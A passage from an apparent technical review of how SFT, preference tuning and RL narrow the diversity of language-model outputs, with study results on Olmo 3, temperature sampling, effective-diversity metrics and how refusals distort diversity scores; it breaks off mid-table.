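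All of this describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach because it is finite, covers a limited set of prompts and adjusts one network that has to answer all of them. The formula explains the direction of the change, but its size has to be measured.

### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

In an early study from 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the diversity of summaries, both within and across prompts. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, the same experiments showed no meaningful difference on instruction following, so even then the effect depended on the task. Developers now train models in more stages, and the effects of each stage have to be measured separately.

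Karouzos and colleagues could separate the stages because the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each one. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter size:

- the base model
- three checkpoints of Think, the version that reasons before it answers: after SFT, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards
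- three checkpoints of Instruct, the version that answers directly, at the same points
- six RL-Zero models, for which the developers applied RL straight to the base model, without SFT or DPO

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks covered summarisation, programming, mathematics, common misconceptions, instruction following, story writing and questions about contested values. For Think, they scored only the final answers, not the reasoning.

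The table shows changes in mean pairwise distance as a percentage of the base model's score. The datasets are CNN/DM (news summaries), GSM8K (grade-school math problems), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), WritingPrompts (stories) and PRISM (contested questions).

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Think: kept | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Instruct: kept |
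|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33% | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30% | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |
| TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21% | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33% |
| WritingPrompts | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| Average of all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost about two-thirds of the base model's semantic diversity. The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 out of a possible 16. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers.

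In the Think model, SFT caused nearly all of the diversity loss. DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity, about a tenth of the 38% that was left when DPO began. In the Instruct model, DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity, more than a third of the 62% that was left. The researchers suggest that DPO removed less from Think because the model had already lost most of its diversity.

SFT removed more diversity than DPO even in Instruct, both on average and on nine of the 15 tasks, although the paper's summary of its results suggests that Think narrows at SFT and Instruct at DPO. DPO removed more on the other six, including news summaries and algebra. On GSM8K, DPO made the Instruct model's answers more varied, and the RL stage then removed more diversity than DPO had added.

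The Instruct figures also obscure a second round of SFT. Instruct's developers started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and fine-tuned it again on different data. In training order, the average changes in diversity for Instruct were a loss of 62% in the first round of SFT, a gain of 24% in the second, and losses of 23% and 5% in the two stages that followed. For the median task, the second round restored 40% of the diversity that the first had removed, so SFT can also increase diversity.

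### More varied words, more similar meanings

As noted earlier, the wording of Olmo 3's stories became more varied while their meanings converged. Averaged across all 15 tasks, lexical diversity, measured by EAD, rose from 0.42 for the base model to 0.58 for both finished versions. Karouzos and colleagues describe lexical diversity as stable or rising across the tasks, but it rose on only ten. It fell on one set of news summaries, two sets of mathematics problems and both sets of programming problems. In grade-school mathematics, for example, it fell from 0.45 to 0.32 for Think and 0.36 for Instruct.

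The rise was largest in open-ended writing. On contested questions, Think's EAD rose from 0.24 to 0.74, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.41 to 0.09. A researcher measuring only wording would have reported that training tripled the model's diversity.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity on average. This fits the formula's prediction for checkable rewards and shows that RL does not always make a model repetitive. It provides little evidence about preference tuning, because preference tuning uses a different kind of reward.

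Most RL-Zero models may also have kept most of their original variety because they had changed much less than the finished assistants. On grade-school mathematics, they answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, as one would expect if their writing hadn't improved.

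Karouzos and colleagues also compared RL-Zero models trained on different rewards. Those trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those trained on code kept 88%. The researchers conclude that narrower rewards remove more diversity. The 99% depends heavily on one task, predicting the output of short programs, on which diversity doubled. Without that task, the average is about 93%, so the difference between the two rewards is smaller than it first appears.

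### Why another group blamed DPO

Peeperkorn and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2025. They used a story-writing task to measure diversity at different stages of training in two earlier models from the same family, OLMo and OLMo 2, with 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, and DPO caused the steepest drop. The final RL stage, which they examined in OLMo 2, had little effect.

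Training data may explain the disagreement. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so a model trained on varied examples should give varied answers, leaving DPO plenty of diversity to remove. If the examples all come from one or two similar sources, the model's answers will be less varied and DPO will have less diversity to remove. The Think examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's second round used a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models, and some of the lost diversity returned.

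Experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support the idea that the diversity of a model's outputs reflects the diversity of its training data. They took the four models they had earlier compared with survey respondents and fine-tuned them on answers from three large surveys. Afterwards, the chance that two answers from a model matched was close to the human level for all four models on every survey. On programming problems, fine-tuning on human solutions moved the variety of models' solutions towards the human level, whether it had started out lower or higher.

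They also proved a limit on how far the two can differ. If C is the chance that two independently drawn answers match, then

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(data ‖ model).

Suppose two people give matching answers 30% of the time, and the model's divergence from the human distribution is 0.01. The model's match rate can differ from the human rate by at most the square root of the divergence, 0.1, so two answers from the model must match between 20% and 40% of the time. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore be about as diverse as the data, which is why narrow data produce a narrow model.

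Two confounds weaken the comparison between Think and Instruct as evidence for the data explanation. The two sets of SFT examples differed in format and content as well as in the number of sources, and the Instruct training began from a model whose outputs had already become less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery partly reflects the effect of retraining such a model, and they call for experiments that change the data directly.

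They also found that SFT removed far more diversity than DPO in both Think and Instruct on WritingPrompts, the story collection from which Peeperkorn and colleagues took their prompts. The data explanation can still account for this, because the older OLMo models learned from different examples, but no one has tested it by swapping the datasets.

The two groups also measured different things. Peeperkorn and colleagues saw the sharp effect of DPO most clearly in two across-prompt measures, recall and MAUVE. MAUVE compares the overall distribution of the model's stories with that of human stories, and it mixes diversity with quality. On their within-prompt measures, which are closer to those used for Olmo 3, diversity declined at each step. The human openings they supplied may also have kept the SFT models from defaulting to their usual patterns. The two results therefore conflict less than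 they appear to, although training data remain the most plausible reason for the difference.

### Changing the method and the data separately

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras came closer to isolating each cause. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to summarise informal Reddit posts and tested how well it adapted to news articles. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1.

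After SFT on the Reddit data alone, the mean pairwise distance between summaries was 0.46. It was 0.24 with DPO and 0.32 with ORPO. Here preference tuning did have an effect of its own, and DPO removed almost half the diversity that SFT had left. That is still much less than the 93% drop in the two-answer example.

The researchers then changed the data. A larger teacher model wrote summaries of the news articles, and they built preference pairs in which the teacher's summary was always the preferred answer and the original human-written summary was always the rejected one. They used these synthetic data for both SFT and preference tuning. The results depended on whether a method was offline, meaning that it learned from a fixed set of answers, or online, meaning that the model generated new answers during training and a reward model scored them:

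| Training | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit data | 0.46 |
| ORPO | 0.32 |
| DPO | 0.24 |
| Offline methods, teacher's data | 0.07–0.08 |
| PPO (online), teacher's data | 0.22 |
| GRPO (online), teacher's data | 0.25 |

PPO is the learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. GRPO, a newer algorithm, generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

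The offline models had learned the teacher's template. Summaries of unrelated articles began with "The article discusses", went on to what the author argued or described, and ended with what the article recommended. This pattern appeared in about 10% of summaries from models trained on the teacher's data and 10.5% of the teacher's own, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries and those from models trained only on Reddit data. Lexical diversity fell too, from an EAD of 0.86 to 0.51, so the pattern of varied words and similar meanings that was common in Olmo 3 doesn't hold everywhere.

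The synthetic data improved quality by the usual measure. For SFT alone, they raised the share of news summaries that a judge preferred to the human reference from 36% to 83%. The judge compared each summary only with its reference, so this measure could not detect that hundreds of summaries had the same structure.

Since both training stages used the teacher's data, the near-total loss of diversity can't be attributed to preference tuning alone. The experiment does show that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of method. It also suggests that the online methods offer some protection, although the reason is unclear. In the domain-shift study, Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the online models stayed varied because they learned from their own answers and because the KL penalty held them near the reference model. In the Olmo 3 study, the same researchers attribute the small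 gain in diversity during Think's final RL stage to the absence of a KL penalty, which they think let the model rediscover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. Neither study compared training runs that differed only in the penalty.

### Prompt format and visible reasoning

Some of the lost diversity might come from how prompts and answers are formatted. Developers train assistants with a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. When Peeperkorn and colleagues gave tuned models the same story task with and without the template, the stories written with it were less varied in nearly every comparison. Researchers who use a template for the tuned model and plain text for the base model are therefore measuring the combined effect of the template and training. The tuned models were still less diverse than their base models when both received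 plain text, so the template explains only part of the gap.

In a similar check, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning to see whether diversity would return. They report that it did not, and conclude that the loss lies in what the model has learned. This holds on most tasks. In grade-school mathematics, for instance, the distance between the finished model's answers was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without.

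Their conclusion that changing the format restores no diversity at all is too broad, because it overlooks summaries. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks. On Reddit posts it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. The share that a judge preferred to the reference dropped from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DM. The added diversity may be little more than the variety found among bad summaries, but it is still an increase.

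### Does a higher temperature bring diversity back?

If tuning makes the leading answers too likely, a possible remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely and requires no further training. In the two-answer example, tuning with β = 0.1 raised the raters' odds to the tenth power. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a temperature of 10 reverses the effect exactly, turning 98% back into 60%. At the more realistic temperature of 2, the first answer still gets 88%.

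A temperature of 10 would also shrink the differences in probability that the reference model had learned between good and bad text. If a garbled answer was a million times less likely than a sensible one under the reference model, and both had the same reward, a temperature of 10 would make it only four times less likely. There are also vastly more ways to write a garbled answer than a sensible one. Raising the temperature therefore makes nonsense more likely, along with answers that are rare because raters slightly preferred another.

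Slocum and colleagues describe ordinary temperature scaling as effective for correcting overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick one of a few letters. For longer text, they found that quality deteriorates quickly at temperatures above 1. When they asked a DPO model for very short stories about a doctor and a close relative, it repeatedly called the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the names and family relationships varied more, but many stories contained strings of characters that were not words. Longer answers are more likely to contain such errors. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 26% of 300-token answers will contain at least one nonsense token, and at a 1% chance, 95% will.

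Temperature can even change which answer is most likely, because it is applied separately at each token. Suppose a model opens a story with "Amelia" 60% of the time and "Boris" 40% of the time. After "Amelia", one continuation has a probability of 80% and ten others have 2% each. After "Boris", there is only one continuation. At temperature 1, the main Amelia story is the most common, at 48%, ahead of the Boris story at 40%. At temperature 2, the Amelia story falls to 21% and the Boris story rises to 45%, since the Boris story has only one continuation and so loses no probability at the second step. Applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole answers would preserve their order, but no sampler can list all possible answers. Slocum and colleagues instead achieve something similar by changing the training objective, one of several training methods for restoring diversity.

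There is some evidence on the other side. Peeperkorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which temperature sampling gave the highest n-gram diversity of several sampling strategies. But n-gram diversity measures variety in wording, which misspellings and nonsense also increase. Developers often combine a higher temperature with top-p sampling to prevent such errors. This also limits how much variety the temperature can add, because an unusual idea may begin with a token that top-p discards.

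Karouzos and colleagues argue that users can't recover the lost diversity at the sampling stage alone, but their own temperature test doesn't establish this. They compared the base model at temperature 1 with top-p 0.7 and at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, and found 11% less semantic diversity at the second setting. Since SFT had reduced Think's diversity by 62%, they could reasonably conclude that their choice of temperature hadn't created the gap between the models. But they changed temperature and top-p together, and they didn't raise the temperature of a tuned model. They rely on earlier work by Verine and others for the claim that changing the temperature can't restore the lost diversity.

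In a more direct test, Kempner Institute researchers used ten open models to simulate groups of people, partly by varying the temperature. In one task, each simulated person chose which of 88 colours went best with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the other, each judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The researchers measured whether the simulated people differed from one another as consistently as real people do, which is stricter than checking whether the answers vary.

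Preference-tuned models generally showed no more of this variety than their untuned or instruction-tuned counterparts. The Gemma models were an exception on the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. Raising the temperature did not bring any model up to the human level on that task, and the researchers note that it often produces incoherent text. Putting unrelated, randomly shuffled text in the prompt increased diversity more than raising the temperature or describing a person to imitate, but the models still showed less variety than humans.

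## Is a loss of diversity bad if the lost answers were poor?

None of the measures so far accounts for answer quality. A base model produces many half-finished stories, crashing programs and wrong sums, which all differ from one another. If tuning removes them, the diversity score falls, although users have lost nothing they wanted. To tell whether this happened, researchers have to measure quality and diversity on the same answers.

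### Counting only the answers that work

*Effective diversity*, as *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* defines it, relies on a validity function and a semantic function. The validity function V(g) is 1 if answer g passes a quality test and 0 if it fails. The semantic function S(g) stands for the answer's meaning, so two answers count as the same when their values of S are equal. For K answers to one prompt,

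effective diversity = (number of different values of S(g) among answers with V(g) = 1) / K.

A program's meaning is easier to determine than that of prose, because it can be observed by running the program. The researchers took 108 programming competition problems and deleted the problem statements, leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function called f. One task supplies lists of four real numbers, and the model can write any function that takes them. A program is valid if it runs without an error and produces output on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if their outputs agree on all the test inputs.

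This validity check needs no judge, but it is easy to pass. A program that always returns 7 is valid, and 16 programs that return 16 different constants would get a perfect score of 1. The researchers got broadly similar results with a stricter rule that required the output to be a list of fewer than 1,000 integers, though a program that always returns the same list would still pass.

They also used 100 story prompts from WritingPrompts. Stories can't be run, so GPT-4.1 mini scored each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories, both from 0 to 1.

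### A flaw in the pairwise formula

The count of distinct valid answers depends on K. If a model knows only three programs and writes them equally often, 16 samples give a score of about 3/16, or 0.19, and 32 samples give about 0.09. That does no harm when every model supplies the same number of answers. It does matter when researchers want to compare only the valid answers, because a better model has more of them. For that purpose they average over pairs instead:

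pairwise effective diversity = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ d(g, g′).

The main text of the paper sets the distance d between two answers to 0 if both are invalid or if both are valid and mean the same, and to 1 otherwise. A valid answer paired with an invalid one therefore counts as fully distant. For example, a batch with eight copies of one working program and eight programs that crash has 64 mixed pairs out of 120, so it scores 0.53 even though it contains only one distinct working program. The unique count for the same batch is 1/16.

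The paper's appendix restates the rule with a distance of 0 if either answer is invalid, which is presumably what the researchers intended. The table compares the versions on invented batches of 16.

| Batch | Unique count | Pairwise, main text | Pairwise, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 valid, all different; 12 invalid | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 14 valid (9 alike, 5 one-offs); 2 invalid | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
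| 8 valid, all alike; 8 invalid | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 16 valid, all alike | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Under the main-text formula, the batch with one usable program scores higher than the batch with four. Replacing the higher-scoring batch's eight crashing programs with more copies of its working one would lower its score from 0.53 to 0.

For stories, the researchers use a soft version:

d(g, g′) = V(g) × V(g′) × (1 − Sim(g, g′)),

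where Sim is the judge's similarity score. If either answer is worthless, the product is 0, so mixed pairs earn nothing. But the formula counts quality twice. A rise in average quality from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the score by about 2.56, enough to offset a 60% fall in the distance between stories. The appendix also gives a version with cut-offs, which as printed checks the quality of only one story in each pair.

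The mixed-pair flaw should not have affected the programming results. According to the appendix, most experiments used the unique count, and the pairwise formula was for comparing valid programs with each other, so there were no mixed pairs. Anyone who implements the formula from the main text will still get misleading scores.

### More valid answers, but more alike

The researchers compared base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Most of the tuned versions came from Tulu, an openly released family built on Llama. Each model wrote 32 answers per prompt, with instructions that included no examples, two examples, or two examples plus reasoning.

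The table shows the change from SFT to RL as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The researchers call anything beyond 0.8 a large effect.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Distance between answers, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
| Effective diversity | +2.49 | +2.76 |
| Diversity among valid answers only | −3.12 | – |

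For programs, RL increased effective diversity, though a measure that ignores quality would show a decrease. The RL models repeated themselves more among their valid programs, but they wrote so many more valid programs that the number of distinct ones rose. The first two batches in the earlier table show the same pattern. All four valid programs in the first batch are different, while nine of the 14 in the second are identical, but a user who wants working programs still gets six distinct ones from the second batch instead of four.

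DPO increased effective diversity on programs much less than RL did. Its gain over SFT was 0.39, small enough to be due to chance. The RL result is also less general than it looks, because it comes from three models, each tested with the three styles of instruction.

The evidence from stories is weaker than the summary suggests. In the appendix's raw scores, effective diversity rose from SFT to RL in only four of nine comparisons and from SFT to DPO in six of twelve, so those scores can't produce the large, consistent gain in the summary. When the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model received no examples, for instance, RL raised quality from 68 to 92 out of 100 but cut the distance between stories from 57 to 21, and effective diversity fell from 22.8 to 16.0. A supplementary test on ten other story prompts found no statistically significant difference between SFT and RL.

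The raw scores support a gain from SFT itself, which beat the base model in 11 of 12 story comparisons. But Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own tuned version, scored below its base model in all six of its comparisons.

### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

Effective diversity is a single number that depends on both how many answers are good and how much the good ones differ. Karouzos and colleagues separated these two factors for Olmo 3 on the six tasks whose answers a program can check: three sets of mathematics problems, the programming sets MBPP and HumanEval, and IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements on the form of the answer.

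The researchers calculated the mean pairwise distance over all 16 answers, D(all), and over the correct answers alone, D(correct), which requires at least two correct answers. If D(all) falls by 0.20 after tuning and D(correct) falls by 0.10, half of the loss is narrowing among correct answers. They attribute the other half to the removal of errors.

| Task | Narrowing among correct answers | Removal of errors |
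|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | over 90% |

Nearly all of the diversity lost on HumanEval consisted of programs that didn't work, whereas most of the diversity lost on IFEval was variety among answers that met the requirements.

However, an answer can count as correct on IFEval by obeying a rule about format and still be dull, confused or false. Some of the 83% may therefore be poor answers that a stricter test of quality would reject.

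The split can also depend on which problems enter the average. A weak model gives at least two correct answers on fewer problems than a strong one, and those are probably easy problems whose solutions tend to be alike. That would make its D(correct) too low, so the calculation would understate how much tuning narrowed the correct answers. Comparing the models only on problems that each solved at least twice would remove this bias.

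For programs, the distance measure also matters. The percentages come from general sentence embeddings. By the structural measure for code, correct HumanEval programs from the Think version of Olmo 3 were 0.53 apart. Karouzos and colleagues contrast this with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but that figure comes from MBPP, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the two sets of problems.

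### When the lost variety was useful

Different correct answers can be valuable even when any one of them would be enough. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on a single attempt, against 81.2% for Instruct. With 16 attempts per problem, Instruct solved more, 98.2% against 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's extra attempts mostly repeating its earlier ones. The explanation is plausible, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the final gap is about four problems.

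They make a similar argument about majority voting among 16 answers. On grade-school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. But much of that difference arises simply because Think was already right 93% of the time and could gain at most seven points.

A fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of algebra problems on one attempt. One was Think with its reasoning switched off. The other was an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, whose correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model.

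The variety among correct answers probably did not cause the larger gain. Voting counts final results, so two correct solutions support the same result whether or not they use the same method. Voting works better when the wrong answers disagree. If a model gets a problem right in six of 16 attempts, the right answer wins if the ten errors give ten different results, but loses if they all agree. Scattered errors can therefore help a system that takes a vote, although effective diversity does not count them.

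Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Too little diversity and too much

So far, more variety among good answers has counted as better, but a model that stands in for survey respondents has to match their variety, not exceed it. Skobelev and colleagues therefore measure diversity against a target, with the ratio

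R = C(model) / C(target),

where C is, as before, the chance that two answers match. For a fixed list of options, C is the sum of the squared probabilities. The model matches the target's diversity when R is 1. A value above 1 means that the model repeats itself too much, which the researchers call mode collapse, and a value below 1 means that its answers are too spread out, or over-dispersed.

If a population splits 50%, 30% and 20% across three options, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that always picks the most popular option has a C of 1 and an R of 2.63. A model that picks each option a third of the time has an R of 0.88. This second model would score higher on an ordinary diversity measure, but it exaggerates how much people disagree.

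In the earlier survey experiments, the three models that repeated themselves too much did so most on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 human answers kept the median R for all four models within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B began closest to that level, but its R rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, before more data brought it back down.

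On programming problems, the four models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning. The two Qwen models were too varied and the two Gemma models too repetitive. The improvement was still present when the researchers compared each model's results on the same problems before and after fine-tuning.

The excess variety in the Qwen models may have come from poor answers. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python. A model that fails in many different ways would look over-dispersed on this test even if its correct programs were all alike. Determining whether the excess variety came from correct or incorrect programs would require the kind of split that Karouzos and colleagues made.

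Small samples can also distort diversity without any preference for typical answers. Imagine that the target is a fair coin and that two models, each trained on a few tosses, learn splits of 70–30 and 30–70. They are right on average, but two answers from either model match 58% of the time instead of 50%. Skobelev and colleagues express this as

average R = 1 + [variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)] / C(target),

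where p(a) is the target probability of option a and b(a) is the average error in the model's probability for it. The variance term covers differences between training runs, like those between the two coin models. Variance and squared bias can only push R up. The last term can push it either way, and it is negative when the model gives too little probability to common options. A model that still treats a 90–10 choice as 50–50 has an R of 0.61.

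To test this, the researchers created two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each language, with 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, models that started from random settings were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most larger ones. In the other, the models started with a strong preference for certain common tokens and were too repetitive even at the smallest size. Both errors shrank as the sample size grew.

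A model can have an R of 1 without having the right answers. If 70% of people say yes to a question and the model says yes 30% of the time, the model's answers match each other exactly as often as people's do. The method also needs a target, which is available for a survey but not for a request for a fictional con artist.

More data helped in these experiments because supervised fine-tuning, unlike preference tuning, trains a model to reproduce its examples. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split among raters with β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model has an R of about 1.86 when measured against the raters' split, and collecting more preferences of the same kind would not lower R.

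## How do refusals change a diversity score?

Refusing a harmless request is a failure, as is writing a program that crashes, but the two affect a diversity score differently. Programs can crash in many different ways, whereas refusals tend to resemble each other and differ from everything else in the batch. A few refusals can therefore raise the score of a model whose other answers are similar, and enough of them can lower the score even when the other answers are varied.

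### A few refusals raise the score

Call any answer that isn't a refusal a completion. If m of the K answers to a prompt are refusals, each pair of answers consists of two refusals, two completions, or one of each. Let d(rr), d(cc) and d(rc) be the average distances for those pairs. The mean pairwise distance is then a weighted average of the three:

D = [m(m − 1) d(rr) + (K − m)(K − m − 1) d(cc) + 2m(K − m) d(rc)] / [K(K − 1)].

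Each weight is the share of pairs of that type. Suppose, for illustration, that K is 16, refusals are almost identical (0.05 apart), completions are fairly similar (0.20 apart), and a refusal and a completion have little in common (0.80 apart).

| Refusals | Pairs of refusals | Pairs of completions | Mixed pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 66 | 48 | 0.43 |
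| 8 | 28 | 28 | 64 | 0.485 |
| 12 | 66 | 6 | 48 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The novelist who asked for a con artist received four refusals in 16 answers. With these distances, those refusals would more than double her batch's score without adding a plot. The score peaks at seven refusals. A batch of 14 refusals and two stories scores 0.23, which is still higher than the score for 16 stories.

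Replacing one completion with a refusal in a batch that has none changes the score by (2/K) × [d(rc) − d(cc)]. This adds 0.075 in the example, but would add only 0.0125 if the completions were already 0.70 apart. Refusals therefore inflate the scores of repetitive models more than those of varied ones. This complicates tuning experiments, because preference tuning can make completions more alike and refusals more common at the same time. Suppose tuning halves the distance between completions from 0.40 to 0.20, and the model starts refusing four times in every 16 answers. The score rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so a researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that tuning had slightly increased diversity.

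Refusals can raise or lower a Vendi Score, depending on how varied the other outputs are. Sixteen copies of one story score 1, and replacing four of them with identical refusals that have no similarity to the story raises the score to 1.75. But if the 16 stories are completely unrelated, the same replacement lowers the score from 16 to 11.3. In distinct-k, all the refusals together usually count as one kind of answer, and they take up places that other kinds could have filled. In measures that pool the words of all outputs, the content of a seven-word refusal has little effect among 200-word stories. But replacing stories with short refusals also shortens the pooled text, which can raise the score.

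### Refusals that fill whole prompts

In the table, each batch has the refusal rate of the model as a whole. But a model may instead refuse some prompts every time and others never. If it always refuses a quarter of its prompts, the average score is

0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.1625.

When each batch contains only refusals or only completions, a 25% refusal rate lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.1625. The same rate raises the score to 0.43 when every batch contains four refusals, because the average then includes the large distances between refusals and completions. In the first case, a researcher would report that the model had lost 19% of its diversity, although its completions were as varied as before.

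Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes. Let q be the probability that the model refuses a given prompt, with mean q̄ and variance v across prompts. If the model's answers are independent and the three distances are the same for every prompt, the expected score is

q̄² d(rr) + (1 − q̄)² d(cc) + 2q̄(1 − q̄) d(rc) − v × [2d(rc) − d(rr) − d(cc)].

The last term depends on how unevenly refusals are spread across prompts, and is zero if every prompt has the same chance of a refusal. With q̄ = 0.25, the score is then 0.416, slightly below the 0.43 in the table because chance gives some batches more than four refusals and others fewer. If the model always refuses a quarter of the prompts and never refuses the rest, v reaches its maximum of 0.1875 and the score drops to 0.1625. Two models with the same refusal rate and equally varied completions can therefore differ in measured diversity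 by a factor of more than two.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public safety benchmarks to six commercial models, then sent each refused prompt four more times, excluding the openly harmful ones. The share of these repeated prompts that drew both a refusal and an answer in the new samples ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable, so most refusals in such a test probably come from prompts that the model refuses in every sample.

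With the illustrative distances, a prompt that the model refuses half the time scores about 0.46 on average, 0.26 more than it would without refusals. A prompt that the model always refuses scores 0.15 less than it would without refusals. Refusals would therefore raise the overall average only if more than about 36% of the affected prompts were ones the model refuses half the time. Jordan's figures are well below that, which suggests that refusals would lower the score on prompts like these.

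But the shares of mixed prompts may be too low. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, four samples will all be refusals 66% of the time, and it will look as if the model always refuses that prompt. Sixteen samples would include at least one completion 81% of the time. The shares also depend on how we count samples that Jordan's two judges disagreed about. Under the most permissive rule, the shares rise to between 21.8% and 34.5%, close to the point where the two effects cancel out.

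Sampling settings can also change whether a model refuses in every sample or only in some. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Qwen2.5 refused some prompts under greedy decoding, but at temperature 2 some of its samples for those prompts no longer opened like refusals. If the model went on to answer in those samples, the batch would contain both refusals and answers, and measured diversity would jump even if the answers were all alike.

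The overall refusal rate affects an across-prompt score that uses one answer per prompt, but the spread of refusals across prompts does not. Refusals usually lower this score because completions for different prompts are already far apart. If refusals are identical and all other pairs of answers are 0.80 apart, a 25% refusal rate reduces the across-prompt distance from 0.80 to 0.75. The same refusals can raise within-prompt diversity while lowering across-prompt diversity.

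### How alike are refusals?

All of these results depend on refusals being nearly identical, which they are for some models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts once each to 16 models and had a judge model classify the responses. GPT-4o gave 144 bare refusals (refusals without a reason), and 72% of them were the same one-line apology. Most of the other bare refusals differed from it only slightly, for example by an added "but". Two bare refusals drawn at random would therefore match exactly more than half the time. These were refusals of different requests, and repeated refusals of one request are probably at least as similar.

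Newer models seem to refuse in more varied ways. Bare refusals made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals but only 9% of those from GPT-5.3, which usually gave an ethical reason. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals included some safer help, such as information about a related, harmless topic. Li and colleagues describe the newer models' refusals as more varied in meaning but give no figure for their similarity. Refusals that vary across requests also may not vary when the same request is repeated. For example, a model that always names the request it is declining will give 200 different refusals to 200 prompts, but it might refuse each prompt in the same words every time.

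Longer, more helpful refusals would change these results because they are likely to be further apart from each other and, since they discuss the topic of the request, closer to the completions. If refusals are 0.30 apart, completions are 0.20 apart, and a refusal and a completion are 0.40 apart, four refusals in 16 answers raise the score to 0.285, a much smaller increase than stock refusals caused. But if the model always refuses a quarter of the prompts, the average score also rises, to 0.225, whereas stock refusals lowered it.

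*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the training target can change how uniform a model's refusals are. The paper compares ways of making a model resist jailbreaks, which are rewordings or additions that trick a model into answering a harmful request. None of these methods is preference tuning. An existing method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), trains the model to give a fixed refusal when under attack. The paper's own method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), trains the attacked model to match the token probabilities that a copy of the model assigns when given the request without the jailbreak.

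They then drew 100,000 answers from each model to plain harmful requests and counted how many were different. They also tested the models on 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A flat refusal declines outright, while an indirect one is less explicit or may include part of the answer.

| Model | Safe prompts answered | Flat refusals | Indirect refusals | Different answers in 100,000 | Share of most common answer |
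|---|---|---|---|---|---|
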